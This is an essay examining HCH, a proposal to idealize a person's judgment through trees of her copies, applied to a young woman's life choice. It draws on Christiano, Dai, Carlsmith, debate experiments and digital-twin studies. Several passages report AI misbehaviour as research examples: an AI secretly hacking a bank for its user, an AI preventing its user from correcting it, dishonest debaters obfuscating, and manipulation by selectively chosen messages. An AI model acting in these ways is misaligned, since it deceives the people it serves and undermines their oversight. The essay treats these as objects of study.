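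The copies a person consults would share her character, which may be part of the problem. Nora, who hurts her friends without noticing, would be consulting a billion Noras. They could establish that her friends are hurt, that some have begun to avoid her, and that people who feel for their friends say they would hate to lose that capacity. Nora might act on learning that she is losing friends, but none of her copies could tell her from experience what sympathy adds to a friendship. Noggle's shy singer would likewise get advice from a billion shy people. If the singer already sees her shyness as a limitation, her copies can try to allow for it, but Nora's copies have no such reason to distrust their own reactions.

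The most distinctive reply is that a tree can split up the comparison. HCH's supporters have used the example of choosing where to buy a house. There may be hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods that differ in safety, price and walkability. One copy could check a single feature of a single neighbourhood. Other copies could combine these findings into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and others could compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. Ruth's copies could do the same with lives. A knockout contest among a thousand lives takes 999 comparisons, which is very few for a tree of this size, and no copy has to consider more than two lives at once. If the difficulty were just that there are too many lives for one mind, this would largely solve it.

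But if the comparisons form a circle, as the votes of Ruth's idealized selves did, the winner depends on the order in which the lives are compared. A circle is less likely among copies with the same character than among a nun, an actress and a teacher. It could still happen if the summary in one comparison emphasizes the convent's silence and the summary in another emphasizes its company.

Someone also has to combine the findings about each life into a verdict. Ruth may know roughly how much more she would pay to live on a safer street, but she is much less likely to know how much silence would make up for never having an audience. That is a large part of what she wanted to find out.

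Research on AI debate shows how demanding this step can be. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who is right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) considers only problems with a "recursive decomposition", meaning that a procedure fixed in advance can check each step from the answers to smaller questions to the answer to a larger one. The procedure may reject some correct steps that are hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. If every question splits into *q* parts and this happens *d* times, checking all the smallest questions takes *q^d* consultations. With ten parts and nine rounds, that is a billion, the size of the bottom level of Ruth's tree, so a good protocol has to avoid checking most of the smallest questions.

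Multiplication has a suitable checking procedure. A similar procedure for lives would check whether answers about silence, company and faith together described a good life for Ruth, so it would already contain much of a theory of her good. HCH doesn't need such a procedure, because Ruth combines the answers by her own judgment. This makes it usable for questions like hers, but leaves no independent check on whether she has combined the answers well.

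*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that formal analyses of debate leave most of the checking to an algorithm. The algorithm consults a human only a few times, and whatever the human decides counts as correct by definition. A proof that a protocol works could therefore show that it reliably followed Ruth's small judgments about the convent, but not that someone who had only read about the convent was in a position to make them.

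### Knowledge that a person can't use on a fragment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about Christiano's proposals, thinks splitting a task can also stop people from using what they already know. His example in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* is translation. A good translator knows much more about two languages than she could explain, and she can use that knowledge only when she has a sentence and its context in front of her. If several copies of her each translate one phrase without seeing the other phrases, much of her skill is wasted.

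Dai's main concern is whether a system built this way would remain helpful and keep its user in control. He thinks people rely on the same sort of inarticulate knowledge to understand what someone means by a request and how best to help. Members who see only small pieces would therefore interpret language too literally and wouldn't notice when a sentence was ambiguous.

Ruth's reaction to a life could similarly depend on seeing the whole. Suppose she would find any single day in the convent dull to read about, but a whole memoir would make her want to live there. If each copy reads about one day, they will all report that it was dull, without hiding anything or making a mistake in their own part of the work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) raises a related worry about problem-solving, that a system modelled on HCH would fall short if hard tasks required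 flashes of insight that trees of humans couldn't reproduce.

Christiano proposed splitting tasks even though he accepted that people lose some abilities when they work on small pieces. In a passage Dai quotes, he said this replaces the original person with "an impoverished overseer". But he thought the loss might be tolerable if the system learned to use outside information well, including human expertise. For example, Ruth's copies could look up what happened to other women who entered convents at nineteen, even if they couldn't explain their own reactions to the idea.

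In the discussion, Dai asked about an AI that makes money for its user by secretly hacking into a bank, because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano thought this would be a failure of competence, and probably an easy one to avoid. He worried more that an AI might deliberately prevent its user from correcting it. That distinction makes sense for an assistant whose user can complain the next day, but it is less reassuring for Ruth, who might need twenty years to discover that her copies had misunderstood what she would want from a convent.

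Giving each copy more to read would help, but Dai argues that a system which learns from people in large chunks may corrupt them and then learn from the corrupted versions, while one that learns in small chunks won't get all the information it needs. A copy who reads a brilliant memoir by a nun might be converted by the writing, whatever the life was like. If she reads only ten lines, she is unlikely to be converted or to learn much. The version of HCH that gives each person a day is a reasonable compromise, because a day is long enough to read a memoir and then talk to someone who disliked it. Dai's objection is much stronger against versions in which members exchange only short messages, and against judgments that depend on more material than anyone could absorb in a day.

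William Saunders, one of the researchers on Ought's experiments, argued that any confidence in HCH's safety should rest on preparing its members for the questions they might get, as well as on their good intentions. He suggested imagining a team that writes down 100 million possible questions, along with the smaller questions to ask for each one and a way to combine the answers. Since nobody could write out a large enough table, the team might instead write a manual and train people to apply it. He compared this to training translators, because a list of every possible translation would be too long.

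A manual could improve Ruth's tree considerably. It might include instructions for her copies to read at least one whole memoir before splitting up the question, to look for people who regretted the life, and to report when a summary seemed more cheerful than its source. Dai objected that the manual's writers would then have to foresee the reasoning problems that some people had hoped the tree would handle itself. In Ruth's case, they would also have to decide how much the copies should focus on daily contentment and how much on achievement. Those instructions could easily determine whether the tree recommended the convent.

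### Film reviews and debates

In an experiment that Ought (2020) describes, people judged claims about film reviews without reading the reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. Another expert picked quotations that counted against these claims.

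Each participant then judged one step of the argument without seeing the others. Some decided whether the quotations supported a smaller claim, and others decided whether the smaller claims, if true, supported the main one. The main claim passed only if every step did. For comparison, the researchers showed people the main claim alone, or with quotations but no smaller claims. The table gives the best results for 49 claims, about half of them true.

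| What the judges had to go on | Verdicts that were correct | True claims that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 42% |

Splitting the judgment preserved some information, since people who saw only the main claim were no better than chance at guessing whether it was true. But the researchers chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results, and other choices lowered the 69% to 59% or 55%. Participants also disagreed a lot about the same steps.

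Some of the failures are relevant to judging lives. A paragraph in one review describes a decent woman's bad luck. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic near a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. No single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. In another review, the words "kids" and "brats" made some characters sound like high-school students. Ebert meant they were immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but hard to show in a short quotation. Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence, and the experts couldn't point it out because they were allowed to reply only with quotations.

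Lives can be misleading in the same way. An actress's letters might be full of parties, good reviews and amusing colleagues, yet never mention the same friend twice. Only someone who read them all would notice, so a copy who read one letter would miss it, and no quotation would show it.

Ought expected larger trees to handle such nuances better, and suggested letting experts reply in their own words. HCH already allows that, so a copy could write that the letters as a whole seem lonely. She could also read an entire film review in a few minutes. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against splitting a judgment into very small pieces. But copies who have to summarize forty years of letters for one another could still fail to convey their overall effect.

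Debate experiments usually let the judge read the whole exchange, so they are a better test of whether people can learn from competing reports than of whether they can split up a judgment. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people who judged claims about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In each debate, two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

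Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that judges did worse with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. Human judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. This suggests a simple improvement to the report model. Before a copy of Ruth forms a view of the convent, she should hear from a nun who stayed and one who left, and let each respond to the other.

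It is less clear that AI models could replace Ruth's copies, as any practical approximation of HCH would require. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used AI models as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

They also had groups of judges discuss their answers. In groups of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave in more often than minorities with the wrong answer, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse groups, minorities with the wrong answer gave in more often. Ruth's copies are about as similar as any group could be. The copies don't normally have to reach agreement, but a feature of the convent that appeals to Ruth for a bad reason will probably appeal to all of them.

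Splitting a question can also make it harder. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent can't find the flaw, even knowing there is one. It proposes having one side split the question while the other only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Ruth's copies aren't trying to deceive her, but they could also split an easy question into harder ones by accident. A friend who knows Ruth well might easily tell her whether she would like the convent, but have no idea how much she values silence or how that would change over forty years.

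All these experiments used questions for which the researchers had an answer. Ought's experts had read the reviews. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 from AI systems' arguments, without access to the scientific articles, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the facts. Researchers have no such answer to check when Ruth's copies decide which life to want for her. They could still test how splitting affects a preference by giving some people two complete memoirs and others summaries that several readers had put together from fragments, then seeing whether both groups wanted the same life. If they did, splitting the memoirs would have lost little that mattered to the choice, though people who had lived those lives might still choose differently.

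## Whether the tree's answers would still speak for the person

Even if Ruth's copies lose very little by splitting up her question, and their answer favours the convent, Ruth can still ask why she should care. Rosati argued that a fully informed advisor might be too unlike a person to have any authority over her. HCH looks like a good way to avoid this problem, because Ruth is the only person in it.

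### Everyone in the tree is Ruth

Each copy is nineteen, likes what Ruth likes, and spends at most a day on the question. None of them has lived through forty years of prayer. The copy at the top reads what the others have written and makes up her own mind, so the answer is what Ruth would say if she had that day and those reports. If the reports don't move her, she can refuse to endorse the convent, however many copies below her favour it.

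The arrangement also helps with Shemmer's complaint that Ruth-Plus has no standard for adjusting her own wants to suit somebody in a very different position. The copy at the top is in nearly the same position as Ruth and only has to say what she wants for herself. She isn't used to a mind without limits, so she is unlikely to conclude that Ruth would be better off dead.

One reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay about galaxy Joe was willing to trust a wiser alter ego over their present self, as long as it stayed within the bounds of human evolution. Every member of HCH stays well within those bounds. Beyond them, the reader expected people's ordinary ways of judging things to fail, because they depend on familiar kinds of minds and surroundings.

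### Reasons that nobody has followed from end to end

It is less clear that the answer belongs to any of these people. If each of the ten-level tree's 1.1 billion members writes one page, and the copy at the top can read 300 pages in her day, she sees about one page in 3.7 million. In strong HCH she can use pointers to follow a line of argument down to the bottom level, but she has time to follow only a few and takes the rest on trust.

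Between them, the copies of Ruth have understood every step, which partly meets Shemmer's demand that advice be justifiable. In mathematics that would usually be enough. If every lemma is correct and the lemmas fit together, the theorem is true even if nobody has read the whole proof.

Desire doesn't pass from step to step so reliably. A copy who reads a nun's account of the night prayers may find it beautiful and report that the nights sound beautiful, but the copy above her reads only the report. By the time the findings reach Ruth at the top, she may have a strong recommendation but no feeling for the thing recommended. She would be rather like Nora, who knew what her advisor wanted for her but couldn't see the appeal.

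Ruth is still better off than Carlsmith was with galaxy Joe, because she can go back to the nun's account and see whether it moves her too. She is more like a citizen reading the conclusions of a huge government department staffed entirely by people who share her outlook. She may have good reason to trust the staff without regarding the conclusions as her own.

Carlsmith's ghost civilization suggests when that trust might end. He begins by consulting an imaginary ghost, which he lets use any technology, talk to anyone past or future, create new creatures, and try out changes to its own mind while a crowd of copies watches for trouble. A civilization of ghosts grows from this, and he asks them what they value.

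As the ghosts become harder to understand, he trusts their values less, though he is still rooting for them. He also wonders how far two such civilizations would diverge if they started out nearly identical.

HCH lacks most of what makes the ghosts strange. Its members can't alter their minds or create other creatures, and none of them lasts long enough to change much. But what they write can still become strange. Copies on one level may coin a term that copies on the next level use to define another, until the reports rely on ideas that take longer than a day to learn. Ruth could require that any copy new to the subject be able to follow every report within her day. That would keep the tree familiar but limit what it could discover. Christiano noticed a similar tension when he described HCH. A more guarded human makes the system more likely to reflect her interests but less capable.

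### Checking the copies, and going in small steps

Carlsmith worries about copies checking copies, and pictures an unending army of Joes who can't move until all their supervisors arrive. In HCH, this becomes a worry about the number of levels. Suppose a tree with ten levels recommends the convent and one with eleven recommends the stage. It seems natural to prefer the taller tree's answer because that tree has had more help, but a twelfth level might reverse the result again.

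This troubles Carlsmith only because the process is supposed to determine what is valuable. He doesn't think it should trouble someone who only wants a process that improves on her present judgment, since she can stop when another level isn't worth the effort.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano had sketched something a bit like the ghost civilization while trying to specify a goal for an AI precisely enough that pursuing it would not obviously lead to disaster. In a comment under the essay, he agreed with Carlsmith that idealized judgment doesn't really work as a definition of what is good. He thought it was a useful heuristic, especially for people too busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another to work out what is good directly.

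He also accepted that an idealized self could too easily pass the test of approving of itself. He suggested taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The early steps would fix whatever was most obviously wrong with people's situation, such as a risk of extinction. People in that better situation could then choose the next step more wisely than we can. Another commenter suggested more mundane steps, saying that someone who is cold and exhausted should get warm and sleep before tackling a hard philosophical problem, and might later organize a conference about it.

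Small steps would suit Ruth well at first, since she has good reason to let a rested Ruth who has spent a week reading decide what to read next. But a series of changes that each seem acceptable can end somewhere she would have rejected at the start. If every step has a 1% chance of introducing a distortion that no later step catches, the risk of at least one such distortion is about 5% after five steps and 63% after a hundred. Ruth can lower the risk by having each later self explain its conclusions to the original Ruth, as long as they remain simple enough to explain.

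Christiano expected the heuristic to stop being useful after a few steps, for a different reason. Once people have fixed the obvious problems, they face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about what is good. He added that even the simple steps depend on values, because a person has conflicting desires and different processes may balance them differently. A quiet week of reading could strengthen the part of Ruth that likes silence. Carlsmith found the small-steps version reasonable and was willing to defer to it over his present self, including on how to continue idealizing. It is therefore a sensible policy for seeking advice, but neither Christiano nor Carlsmith treated it as a definition.

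### An answer that makes people repeat it

Without a limit on the number of levels, more than one machine can fit the definition of HCH. One such machine always returns a message that persuades its reader to repeat it. If Ruth asks this machine about the convent, she reads the message and copies it out, so the machine has imitated her correctly.

Mathematicians call such a self-consistent solution a fixed point. A participant in an online discussion of HCH suggested another, in which every copy is convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy believes this because the copies she consulted did. Ruth might well enter the convent because of this belief, although no copy had found a reason to hold it.

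Nobody has to be brainwashed for this to happen. Suppose that Ruth puts her whole question to the machine three times and usually gives the majority answer. One time in ten she ignores the machine and decides alone, and she then picks the convent 60% of the time. Let *x* be the chance that the machine picks the convent on any one occasion, with each occasion independent of the others. The chance that at least two of three answers favour the convent is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. A machine that imitates Ruth correctly must therefore satisfy

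*x* = 0.9(3*x*² − 2*x*³) + 0.06.

Three values of *x* do so: about 7%, 47% and 95%. One correct imitation of Ruth nearly always picks the convent, and another nearly always picks the stage.

Limiting the number of levels removes the ambiguity. The copies at the bottom have nobody to consult and pick the convent 60% of the time. Their choices determine how the copies above them behave, and so on up the tree. With ten levels, the copy at the top picks the convent about 95% of the time, though she has learned nothing about convents. The tree has turned a mild leaning into near certainty by having copies agree with one another. This might help if the leaning reflected something true about Ruth's good and the copies' mistakes were independent. If the leaning came from a pleasant visit the week before, the tree would only have made that visit more influential.

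Another participant in the discussion replied that nobody should count on a method magically finding the right solution, so people have to rule out the bad ones by design. Limiting the number of levels rules out some of them. Persuasive messages are harder to rule out, because a copy at the bottom of a limited tree could still stumble on one and send it upwards. Ruth would want to block messages that hijacked her copies without blocking arguments that convinced them, so she needs a way to tell the two apart.

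### Telling deliberation from manipulation

Dai raised this problem with Christiano in a different setting. He imagined telling an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in his name, over a long period, until Christiano adopted some moral theory. The conversation would look like an ordinary philosophical discussion, and Dai asked how software meant to protect Christiano could tell it apart from an honest attempt to discuss what is right.

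Christiano thought that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one, so a defender as capable as the attacker should be able to spot it. He conceded that this is less clear if nobody can say how deliberation differs from manipulation, and that we have no definition of the ideal deliberation that a manipulative message would disrupt.

He then described an attack in which no single message looks suspicious. The attacker generates several things that a person might naturally say and always sends the one that best supports the conclusion the attacker wants. Christiano expected a capable defender to notice after a while that the errors all favored the same conclusion.

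HCH could do this to Ruth without any attacker. Suppose a copy asks ten others to describe the convent and passes on the most appealing description. All ten are honest, but by chance some make the place sound better than others. If their appeal follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than a typical one. If a hundred descriptions were each chosen this way, their average would still be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, even if every sentence in them were true, whereas the average of a hundred chosen at random would nearly always be within 0.3 standard deviations of the typical appeal.

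Ruth could tell her copies to pass on descriptions at random. But the most appealing description may also be the most perceptive, written by the one copy who grasped what the nuns love about their life, and a random choice could discard it. Whether choosing the most appealing description misleads Ruth or teaches her something depends on what the convent is worth to her, which is what she is trying to find out.

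It may help to borrow a standard from a process that people already accept. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx 2026) judges conversations with AI against the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organizers record participants' opinions before and after. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models and compared their changes of opinion with those in earlier polls on the same 65 proposals. People who discussed the proposals with a model tended to shift in the same direction as the polls' participants. A control group who talked to the models about travel showed no such pattern.

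Hewitt and colleagues point out that people can arrive at similar opinions by very different routes. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together in the deliberative polls, but not after talking to the models. The benchmark also works only because its designers first decided that deliberative polls are a good kind of influence.

Ruth needs such a standard too. She might decide beforehand that nobody may choose material for its emotional effect. That rule could be mistaken, because it would come from her present attitudes, but a purely neutral test probably couldn't replace it. The rule seems good enough for getting advice, since she can revise it if it works badly.

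### Advice and definition

Suppose the tree recommends the convent only because a tired copy misread a letter and reported resigned nuns as content. If Ruth uses HCH as evidence of what is good for her, she has received bad advice, and she may find this out after two years and leave. But if HCH defines what is good for her, the advice can't be wrong, and we get the absurd result that the convent is good for her because a tired copy misread a letter.

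An advisor can still be useful despite such mistakes, but one clear case is enough to refute a definition. A defender might reply that the definition assumes copies who never misread anything. But such copies are no longer ordinary Ruths, and the theorist has to say how much better they are than she is, which is the problem HCH seemed to avoid.

The main objections to HCH have quite different effects on the two uses:

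| Problem | HCH as evidence of Ruth's good | HCH as a definition of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with ten and eleven levels disagree | Ruth should be less confident | The theorist must justify a number of levels |
| Several sets of answers fit the unlimited version | Ruth can use a limited tree | Her good has no single definition |
| Reports leave out what convent life is like | The answer is less reliable | Her good doesn't depend on what the life is like, except as reports convey it |
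| The copies share Ruth's blind spots | She can ask other people too | The blind spots help to determine her good |
| Ruth can't follow the reasons | She needs grounds to trust the tree | Something is good for her even if she never sees why |

In an online debate about proposals like Christiano's from 2012, one critic argued that we can describe how an idealized group of people might go wrong, for example by becoming twisted in their unusual surroundings. If we can recognize these results as failures, the critic said, the group's verdict can't be what we mean by human values. Another participant answered that the idealized people can foresee such failures as well as we can. They could quarantine part of the process and examine it from outside, so any failure we can anticipate should not occur.

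The critic was not convinced that they would notice in time, since they might already have altered themselves. This worry is weaker for HCH, whose members can't alter themselves. The critic also thought that different people spot different flaws, so the group would need many kinds of people, and HCH has only one kind.

Ruth's freedom to refuse is also worth much less if HCH defines what is good for her. The copy at the top can reject the reports, but the actual Ruth has no say after the copy answers. She may read the answer and feel nothing, yet the convent would still count as good for her. A theorist could reply that the copy's consent counts as Ruth's, since they were the same until that morning. But the copy has since spent a day reading carefully prepared reports, and Ruth wants to know whether that day enlightened or misled the copy.

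HCH is therefore much easier to defend as a source of advice, though Ruth still needs some reason to think the advice is good. She could test a tree on smaller questions, such as whether she would enjoy a week's retreat, and see how often it was right. A good record would justify some trust in the tree's forecasts of what she will enjoy. It would give her less reason to trust the tree's judgment about which ends she should have, because questions like the one about the retreat don't test that.

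### Imitations of a person

Any real version of HCH would replace the copies with a model's predictions of what Ruth would say. The answers would then speak for her only if the predictions were accurate for her in particular, not just for people in general. Several recent studies bear on this by examining "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of tests. Each person's twin was a model given their answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, economic preferences and other matters. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, with 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes in total. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. The model scored 0.746 when given only demographic facts such as age and religion,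 and 0.734 when given nothing about the person. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.20, so the twins captured only a little of how people differed from one another.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why the accuracy figures look good. If most people rate a film 7 out of 10 and Ruth rates it 5, a model that guesses 7 for everybody will seem fairly accurate about her. Across four datasets, the average of other people's answers was always more accurate than the models' predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average.

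People's inconsistency doesn't explain most of this failure. In one dataset, 2,058 people answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in how their answers differed from the average was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most but dislikes coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Two models trained further on human answers did worse than the originals.

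These results make a better-known finding harder to interpret. As Ahn and colleagues recount, Joon Sung Park and others built agents from self-reports by about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But on a similar measure in another dataset, a model scored 89.0%, while guessing the average answer scored 92.6%. An agent could therefore score 85% by capturing a particular person's views well or mostly by predicting what people in general tend to say.

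Models seem to be worst at answering for unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's social media posts and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as the people who wrote them. The models did better with people whose traits were near the middle of the range. For those at the extremes, they often gave answers close to the middle, and longer extracts from someone's posts did not reliably help. Ruth may be an extreme case, since few nineteen-year-olds are drawn to a life of silence.

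Some of these models are old by now, but in Peng and colleagues' data the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. Not all builders of digital twins aim for a perfect likeness. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as "by design a lossy representation" and requires only behaviour that a similar person might have shown. That may be fine for market research, but Ruth was worried about taking advice from someone who merely resembled her, so for her such a twin would bring back the alienation objection. Consulting the model a billion times wouldn't help, because every copy would repeat the same errors.

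All four studies concern people's current views or traits. HCH needs a model to predict what Ruth would think after a day of reading and consultation, and accurate imitation of her present opinions wouldn't show that the model could do this. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, although they compare groups rather than individuals. They built agents from the survey records of 498 respondents to a South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents failed to match either the participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed.

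In a separate part of the study, agents with invented Korean identities debated public policy in groups of six. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides over three rounds. But in five of the six models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place whether or not the agents could see one another's arguments. With the main model, groups also finished close together on six of seven questions, whether they began unanimous on either side or evenly split. The agents seem to have been drifting towards positions the model favoured, regardless of their assigned identities. If Ruth's imitated copies did the same, they could appear to reflect carefully and agree that she should enter the convent, but their agreement would reveal more about the model than about her.
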